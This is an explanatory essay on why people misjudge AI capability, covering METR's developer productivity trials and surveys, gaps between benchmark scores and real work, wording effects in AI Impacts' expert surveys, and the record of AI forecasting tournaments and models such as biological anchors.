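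The best plan is to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. With ten problems of each kind, that yields an average of 14.4 correct answers, compared with 13.2 from using the AI for everything and 10.1 from using people for everything. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, and 55% found the best plan. When the experimenters presented the same AI as a "black box", 15% did so and 73% found the best plan. The experimenters had picked success rates that made overuse likely, so the 34% doesn't show how often people overuse AI at work. But the difference between the groups suggests that a humanlike presentation encourages people to judge an AI as they would a person.

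In a field experiment, the same habit made people trust an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents and expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Other parents had rated the mistakes as equally useless, but some as more reasonable than others. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, explaining where in the car to install one is a more reasonable mistake than recommending a brand of baby food. People's belief in Dewey's abilities fell by 80% more after the less reasonable mistakes than after the more reasonable ones. Of those who saw the less reasonable mistakes, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones.

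Most of Dewey's answers were highly useful, so people were probably wrong to give up on it because of a strange mistake. The effect on actual use is less certain, because only about 6 people in one group (1.3%) and about 15 in the other (3.3%) used Dewey afterwards.

Professional training doesn't prevent people from misjudging what AI can do. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 made highly trained consultants less productive when they misjudged whether it could do a task.

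### Did AI save time, or did the work only feel easier?

Using a system for weeks should give people a better idea of what it can do, but they still have to estimate what would have happened without it. A programmer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long the same task would have taken her alone. She does know whether the work felt easier, which is much simpler to judge than whether AI saved her time.

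METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial comparing developers' predictions of how AI would affect their speed with the measured effect (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 developers had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

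The researchers also described the study to outside experts and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The table compares what everyone believed with the result.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| 34 experts in economics, forecast | 39% less |
| 54 experts in machine learning, forecast | 38% less |
| The developers, before starting the tasks | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
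| Measured result | 19% more |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it and afterwards believed they had needed 80. The measured effect implies 119 minutes. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but even the lower end is far from the 20% saving the developers thought they had made.

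The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to newer tools, smaller projects or developers who knew their code less well. It still matters that experienced people got the direction of the effect wrong even after doing the work. They weren't bad at estimating time in general, since their predicted task times correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it.

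One possible explanation for the developers' belief is that working with AI felt easier. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. Waiting may well be less tiring than coding. One developer said working with AI felt like less effort, but another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests they found some value in it.

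The trial did not isolate this explanation, and Becker and colleagues list trading speed for ease among the factors whose role is unclear. To test it, researchers would have to ask developers how hard each task felt, then compare tasks that took equally long to see whether developers thought AI had saved more time on the ones that felt easier. The developers may also have been repeating their original expectation, since their two estimates were only four points apart. Felt effort also can't explain the outside experts' forecasts, because those experts never did the tasks.

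Domenic Denicola, who took part in the trial as the maintainer of a million-line project, wrote that AI had seemed to speed him up, though he now thinks it slowed him down. Getting the AI to write repetitive tests without his help became a kind of game that he enjoyed more than writing them himself. His main reservation is that participants worked on one task at a time, and he expects larger savings from running several AI agents in parallel. He also notes that the tools were new and that being recorded kept him from getting distracted. He had little experience with AI agents but doubts that this was a major cause of the slowdown.

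The trial data partly support that last point. Developers had similar slowdowns whether or not they had used Cursor before, although the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience with it worked faster with AI. Several participants said they used AI too much because they were in an experiment, but Becker and colleagues found no clear difference between them and the rest.

### What did METR find in 2026?

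METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and another 47 developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

However, METR (2026) thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI cuts the time by 10% for half of them and by 60% for the other half. If she holds back the second half, the trial will measure a saving of 10% instead of the true 35%. METR had also cut the pay from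 $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers choosier. In addition, people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR believes that AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much. If so, a developer who claimed a 20% saving in 2026 might have been right, although the same claim had been wrong before.

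In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. For speed, the median was 3 times. METR prefers the question about value because a researcher might use AI to quickly build an elaborate chart that the project hardly needs. It suspects that people asked about value often think about speed instead. If they do, they are answering an easier question, and their estimates of value will tend to be too high.

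METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. METR thinks the most likely explanation is that they adjusted their estimates because they knew about the first trial. Other possible explanations are that they adjusted too far, that AI helps less with their work, or that they are less free to switch to tasks where it helps more. Nobody measured what the respondents produced, so the survey results can't distinguish between these explanations. METR was able to check the public work of two of the seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions, and is confident that both were exaggerating.

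The respondents were also unusual. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to. According to METR, the 2025 trial is still the only study that has compared people's estimates of how much AI sped them up with measurements of the same effect in the same people. The evidence that people who use AI overrate the time it saves therefore depends heavily on data from 16 developers.

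Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees of Anthropic, which develops Claude, estimated in informal polls in October that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which spent more than two months examining the company's data, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. The first estimate is of individual work speed and the second is of the pace of model improvement. These can differ because an individual can write code much faster while the company still waits for experiments to finish. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered them with little thought.

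Experts can also underestimate AI capability. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic before it saw the data. The public can't check the finding, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

### Do test scores show how AI will do at work?

The outside experts in METR's 2025 trial had never seen the developers work, but they may have known about earlier experiments and benchmark results. In one experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, AI made programmers 56% faster at building a very basic web server. Any expert who relied on such results was using AI's performance on test tasks to predict how it would do on large, mature projects. METR didn't ask the experts for their reasons, so this is only a plausible explanation of their forecasts.

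Benchmark tasks differ from ordinary work in ways that tend to favour AI. They are usually self-contained, need little background knowledge and have a result that a computer can check. Becker and colleagues found preliminary evidence that AI agents working alone could often write the core of the required code, but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Suppose an agent's code passes the automatic tests on 80% of tasks, but the project's maintainers would accept only half of that code. The benchmark score would be 80%, but the project could use the agent's work on only 40% of tasks.

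In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam tried to measure this gap for current systems in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, using data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own researchers' use of AI. He found an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google.

Naam compared these figures with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In METR's data, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on this index. The resulting estimates were roughly nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's figure, and roughly six hours, or 41 times Google's. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than such estimates predict.

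Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer needs. Someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this difference and says that METR understood it. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose a system completes 95% of 15-minute benchmark tasks, 90% of one-hour tasks and 80% of four-hour tasks. If missing information at work makes it fail 15% of the tasks it would otherwise complete, whatever their length, its success rate falls to about 81% on 15-minute tasks and 68% on four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon then drops from four hours to little more than 15 minutes. A 33-fold difference in horizon can therefore come from a much smaller difference in success rate.

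Naam's figures may have another weakness, because researchers choose which tasks to give to AI. If they give better models messier problems of the same length, success rates at work will rise more slowly than the models' abilities. Benchmarks avoid this by giving every model the same tasks, but they mainly include tasks that are easy to score.

METR largely agrees with Naam about the direction of the gap. Its May survey report noted a common concern that benchmark results overestimate what AI can do in practice. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published at about the same time as Naam's post, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe abilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that leading models can now finish tasks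 that take people about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The update also included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its employees considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The employees' assessment of the tests is itself a human rating, but designing such tests is their job.

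Naam and METR disagree more about what the benchmark trend means. Naam calls the charts badly misleading about current abilities and future growth. METR's figures for Anthropic suggest real acceleration, at least on well-defined tasks, and METR attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Naam accepts the measured acceleration but cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of it. METR concedes that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate improvement. Both could be right if AI is improving quickly at tasks with checkable results and more slowly at the rest of a researcher's job.

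The figures from work are as easy to misread as the benchmarks. A manager who learned that AI fails one in five 16-minute jobs would underestimate it by concluding, as they might about a person with that record, that it could do only tiny jobs. Faisal lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that finish week-long tasks.

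## Which easier questions do forecasters answer about future AI?

Unlike people who judge today's AI systems, forecasters can't try out the systems they are asked about. They usually have to say when AI will reach some level of ability, though it is often unclear what would count as reaching it.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents have to say when this will be feasible, even if nobody has done it by then. Nobody can directly observe that something is feasible if it hasn't been tried. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that another team ran a follow-up in 2019 but reworded the definition, so its results are hard to compare with the others.

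Even people given the same definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) can disagree about whether it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The poll is too small to be a good guide to opinion in the field, but it shows how loose the definition is.

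Feedback on AI forecasts also comes late, whereas a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. It did not arrive by 2025, but an event correctly given a 10% chance fails to happen nine times out of ten, so the researchers have learned almost nothing about their accuracy.

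Progress is rarely linear. A benchmark score can stay near zero for years, climb steeply, and then flatten as it approaches 100%, so the latest gain is a poor predictor of the next one.

In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents had given a great deal of thought to when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and Grace and colleagues estimate that the whole survey took about 16 minutes. People tend to answer an easier question when the one they are asked is hard and they have little time to think.

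### How much does the wording change the date?

AI Impacts asked respondents when future events would happen, and randomly assigned each respondent one of two question formats. Half gave the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats measure the same beliefs, so the two groups' answers should have agreed.

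Forecasters expected AI to arrive later when they were asked for probabilities than when they were asked for years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers from 2023. Asked how many years it would be until machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task, the median respondent answered 20. Asked how likely this was within 20 years, the median respondent answered 30%, and the median reached 50% only for the 40-year period. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. This put the 50% chance 17 years away when respondents were asked for years and 34 years away when they were asked for probabilities. Respondents who gave probabilities also expected AI later in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

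Because the assignment was random, the wording must have caused the difference. It is harder to say which easier questions people answered. People given a 20-year period might ask themselves how much the world usually changes in that time, while people asked to name a year might ask themselves which date feels about right. A commentary on the 2023 results, *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that respondents assumed things would keep developing at a normal pace. Nobody has tested these explanations by having separate groups answer the suspected substitute questions.

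The public may be more sensitive to wording than AI researchers are. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about the risk that AI will wipe out humanity. Those who first saw the odds of various rare events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who saw no such examples.

AI Impacts also varied the event it asked about. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do all *tasks* better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for all *occupations*. The table gives the year in which each event reached a 50% chance, combining both ways of asking about dates. The latest figures come from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, published in September 2026, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

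| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore not be much later, if at all. Respondents instead gave the more demanding event, doing every task, the earlier date, an error that resembles the one in the Linda problem. However, different people judged the two events, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent.

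The two groups' questions also differed in other ways. Only the people judging tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people judging occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to become automatable. They may then have simply given the date for that job, which would be sensible because all occupations are automatable only when the last one is. The people judging tasks had no such reminder of the hard cases and may instead have asked themselves when AI would be about as clever as a person.

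The word "all" is unlikely to explain the gap, because respondents in 2023 gave later dates for surgeons alone, and for AI researchers alone, than for all tasks. "Occupation" may have made people think of licences, employers and patients who want a human surgeon, despite instructions to ignore whether anyone would adopt the technology. Giving both groups the same introductory questions would show how much of the gap comes from the wording. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, and Portfolio reports that the reason was still unclear in the latest survey.

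Respondents also disagreed much more than these dates suggest. In the 2023 forecasts for all occupations by 2080 and by 2100, Adamczewski found one large group with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%. He also found that other writers had reported the date for tasks far more often than the much later one for occupations. Combining the forecasts for tasks and occupations, he suggests telling readers that the median expert thinks full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. The middle half of experts put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

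The 2024 sample may lean towards later dates for another reason, one that rewording the questions would not correct. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues, where the companies building the most advanced systems now publish less. Portfolio says the survey team thinks researchers at those companies are probably underrepresented.

### What happens when forecasters extend a straight line?

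Suppose the best AI system scores 2% on a new benchmark and its successor scores 4% a year later. A forecaster has to predict the best score five years after that. The easier question is how many points the score gained in the last year. The answer is two, and five more years of two-point gains give 14%.

A forecaster could instead assume that the odds of solving a task grow by the same factor each year. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 2% means odds of 2/98 and a score of 4% means odds of 4/96. They have risen by a factor of about 2.042. Multiplying by this factor five more times gives

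(4/96) × 2.042⁵ ≈ 1.48

and odds of 1.48 correspond to a score of 1.48/2.48, or about 60%. Statisticians describe this as equal steps in log-odds, because multiplying a number by a constant factor adds a constant amount to its logarithm.

| Years after the 4% score | Straight line | Equal steps in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 8% |
| 2 | 8% | 15% |
| 3 | 10% | 26% |
| 4 | 12% | 42% |
| 5 | 14% | 60% |

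The two forecasts are only two points apart after one year, so the first new result will hardly show which method is better, but they differ greatly in later years. Doubling the score each year would not work either, since it would give 128% after five years. Using log-odds keeps the forecast below 100% and fits the way many benchmarks behave. If most tasks are of medium difficulty, steady improvement solves a few easy ones first, then many, and finally the hardest few.

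Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says he made this mistake in his own forecasts. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large an improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. He says he also forecast too little progress for a different reason. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a judgement about uncertain evidence, and it could have been reasonable even though it turned out to be wrong.

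People underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 and asked them to extend each one by several steps. Each number in this series is about 2.7 times the one before, so five steps later it reaches about 22,000. It was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. They also did badly with graphs, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their answers.

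These participants could see the numbers and had no reason to doubt that the pattern would continue. AI forecasters do have reason to doubt it, and many work with exponential trends every day. The experiments make it plausible that some forecasters rely on the size of the last gain, but don't show how many do.

Assuming equal steps in log-odds can also mislead. If the first system in the example had a true score of 3% and got 2% by bad luck, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.35, and the same calculation gives about 16% after five years instead of 60%. On a test with 100 questions, a single answer accounts for that difference. A forecaster with two low scores should give a wide range, whichever curve she prefers.

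Grace and colleagues assumed a constant rate of progress in one of their own estimates. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since the researchers started working in it. If a researcher said her area had covered 40% of the distance in ten years, the remaining 60% would take another 15 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years. Yet 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. If that 60% were right and the acceleration continued, 19 years is too long. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored acceleration.

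### Do forecasters judge tasks by how hard people find them?

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and that natural selection has made these abilities so efficient that people use them without effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels difficult because people are not very good at it. The effort a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide to how much machinery the task needs.

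Forecasters who judge how hard a task is for machines by how hard it is for people will tend to predict that machines will see and move sooner than they do, and do things like advanced mathematics later than they do. A famous example of the first mistake is Seymour Papert's 1966 plan at MIT to have students build a significant part of a visual system over one summer. Researchers worked on computer vision for decades afterwards. The project may have looked small because seeing takes people no effort, but Papert's plan does not include the reasoning behind his estimate.

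The 2023 survey may contain an example of the second. Respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, including folding laundry, assembling LEGO from instructions and running a five-kilometre race as a two-legged robot. The six exceptions were wiring a house, working out the physical laws of a virtual world, repeating a published machine-learning study, carrying out and writing up a new one, proving publishable theorems, and solving a famous open problem in mathematics. All but the wiring are research tasks that few people can do. Respondents also expected their own job, AI researcher, to be automated later than the jobs of truck drivers, salespeople and surgeons.

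The forecasts for mathematics now look much too late. Todd reports that in December 2024 the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054. But OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result.

Respondents would produce this pattern if they judged the tasks by how hard they are for humans, but there are other explanations. Language models in 2023 were bad at mathematics, so a researcher could have given a late date based on the performance she had seen. People also know their own work better than other people's, so researchers may think of obstacles in research but overlook those in a salesperson's job.

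AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so someone could test the idea as Kahneman and Tversky did with Tom W. A separate group would rank the 39 tasks by how hard they are for people, and the researcher would compare that ranking with the forecast dates. Tasks that are hard for people but easy for machines would provide the best evidence. There is better evidence that people use human difficulty to judge today's systems, where Dreyfuss and Raux compared predictions about ChatGPT with predictions about people.

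Moravec's observation is also a poor forecasting rule if it is taken to mean that anything effortless for people must be hard for AI. That rule would have been wrong about recognising a face in a photograph or holding a casual conversation, which AI systems now do well. Moravec chose tasks that illustrated his point. Multiplying large numbers is hard for people and easy for computers, but many other tasks are easy for both or hard for both, and they get little attention because they aren't surprising.

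### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. A forecaster who has no idea when it will come might choose a period that is long enough for several breakthroughs but short enough to interest an audience. She would then be answering the question of how long a wait sounds sensible, and would give the same number of years if asked again ten years later.

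Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from around 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They found no support for the rival idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to see it. They also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like predictions that had already failed.

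In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported an error in the comparisons between groups of predictors, so the claim that experts' predictions are indistinguishable from everyone else's is doubtful. The collection also includes only predictions that people chose to publish. Someone who expects AI in 20 years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in 200, so predictions of about 20 years could be common in print without being common among researchers.

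Surveys reduce this problem by asking people who had not volunteered a prediction, and their results don't fit the joke. For all tasks, the predicted wait until a 50% chance was 45 years in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in the survey from December 2024. The predicted date therefore barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved much earlier. If researchers had been repeating a comfortable number of years, the wait would have stayed the same and the date would have moved later.

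Of the substitutes considered here, a standard waiting time has the weakest evidence. In Adamczewski's data from 2023, the median wait until a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks was exactly 20 years, but respondents certainly like round numbers, and rounding an estimate is different from answering an easier question. Someone whose best estimate is 18 or 23 years may write 20 because she knows she can't be precise, and such small errors largely cancel out in an average. The answer also changed with the question. People who gave a wait for all occupations had a median of 70 years, so "20 years" was not an automatic reply to any question about advanced AI.

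### What if the forecaster states the easier question openly?

Forecasters cannot avoid answering easier questions, because nobody can observe the future. But they can say which question they answered and why it should be a good proxy for the harder one, so that others can check whether it works.

The best-known example is the report on "biological anchors" that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 as a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. She replaced the question of when AI would match human abilities with the question of when developers could afford enough computation to train such a system. She made several guesses at the amount required, for example by comparing it with the computing capacity of the human brain, and took a weighted average. She then estimated how quickly the available computation would grow, which gave a forecast centred on the early 2050s.

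The growth she estimated was in *effective* computation, which combines the amount of computing developers can buy with how efficiently they use it. If a system needs G times as much effective computation as developers have now, and the supply multiplies by g each year, the wait is

years = log G / log g

Suppose, for illustration, that G is a trillion and that developers get 3.6 times as much raw computation every year. If better methods also make each unit of computation 30% more useful every year, g is 3.6 × 1.3, or about 4.7, and the wait is about 18 years. If they make it three times as useful, g is about 10.8 and the wait is about 12 years. A wrong assumption about better methods can therefore move the date by about six years, and readers can trace the error to that assumption.

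*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how John Crox compared the assumptions in Cotra's forecast, and in a later version by Tom Davidson, with data that the research group Epoch had gathered by 2025. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, but she did not account for training runs getting longer and greatly underestimated how quickly researchers would find more efficient methods. The table shows the efficiency figures, converted so that they can be compared.

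| Source of the estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Time to halve the computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition, 2012–2019 | About 68% | 16 months |
| Cotra's assumption | 30% | About 32 months |
| Epoch's later data | 200% | About 8 months |

Cotra based her figure mainly on a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation later programs needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. She assumed slower progress than they had found, because researchers could aim directly at a narrow test like that one but not yet at a system that would transform the economy. She also wrote that she had done very little research on this input and expected many readers to change it.

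She needed to know how fast efficiency would improve in the most advanced systems, but she in effect answered how fast it had improved on a task that someone had measured. Later research found that the apparent rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made many of the possible gains. But her adjustment explains only part of the error, because even the unadjusted 68% was far below 200%.

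Others could also change one part of the model and keep the rest. In 2023 Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Someone who thinks comparisons with the brain are irrelevant can give that as a reason to reject the whole approach.

It is too early to say the forecast itself was wrong. The retrospective calls a date in the 2050s implausible because most people who follow the subject now expect AGI sooner, but they could be mistaken too. The error in the efficiency figure is better established because it concerns years that have already passed. Nobody can check the survey date of 2042 for a similar error, because respondents gave only years and probabilities, not their assumptions.

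## How wrong have forecasts of AI capability been, and in which direction?

Since 2021, AI's test scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected, in some cases reaching predicted levels several years early. Forecasts that AI would soon replace an occupation or surpass every human mind have usually been too early. The record is short, and some forecasters have made both kinds of error in the same survey.

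### The forecasts of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, paid for forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. His research group had made one of the benchmarks, a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to how accurate their probabilities turn out to be.

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first forecasts from a forecasting contest with the results. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and a little over 50% by June 2025, but it had already reached 50.3% by June 2022. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the best score was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasts.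 AI also did somewhat better than forecasters expected on a test using short videos, but somewhat worse at recognising images altered to fool it.

Hypermind limited how wide a range people could enter, which made some forecasts look more certain than the forecasters were. The limit doesn't explain the error on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, whose tool had no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be above 50.3% in 2026.

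The MATH result came from Minerva, a model released on the date the forecasts were for. The previous record was about 7%, so if Minerva had been released a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Forecasters did better a year later. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below the middle of Steinhardt's own forecast, and that the MMLU score was somewhat above the middle of his forecast. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was about as accurate as he was. Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again much too low.

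### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to predict threats to humanity and related developments. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to what later happened in AI, including results on QuALITY, a reading test, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils.

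| What happened | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Some of the superforecasters' caution came from missing a recent result. In their first forecasts, they gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 score on MATH would exceed 55%. Steinhardt points out that they had not accounted for Minerva, which had just scored 50%. The specialists may have done better simply because they heard about Minerva in time.

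The same groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and specialists 600,000. So a general habit of underestimating technology can't explain the errors about AI.

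Across all 38 questions that had an answer by 2025, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but still no better than the rule. The rule had an advantage because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

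### Did forecasters do better in 2025 and 2026?

In June 2025 the institute began a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts include leading computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

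One question was about AI's best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The best score at the time was 19%. The median expert expected it to reach 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd, a panel member who reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October 2026, reports that the score reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so AI passed the experts' figure more than four years early. Todd had expected 32% by the end of 2026.

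In the meantime, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update to the test corrected errors in 42% of its problems. A system loses points for correct answers when the answer key is wrong, so part of the rise from 40% to 94% may come from the corrections.

The panel's forecasts for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, were also too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's post on these forecasts, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. A reader pointed out that this meant five of 15 problems, and that the previous leading models had solved three between them. Because each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, the improvement was smaller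 than the percentages suggest. Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, which conflicts with the institute's figure, but both are well above the 14% forecast for 2026.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a baseline of 1.5 hours and median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. Todd says that AI had reached the three hours most people expected. That was strictly true only of the public's median, but the result was less than half an hour short of the other two, with seven months of the year left.

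The experts' answers to two questions about the horizon are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months. But the median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours only in 2030. Getting from 3.4 to eight hours takes about 1.2 doublings, so each doubling after 2026 would take roughly two and a half to more than three years. Some experts may have had reasons to expect such a slowdown. Others may have answered the two questions without checking that their answers agreed, much as AI researchers gave different dates when AI Impacts changed the wording of its questions.

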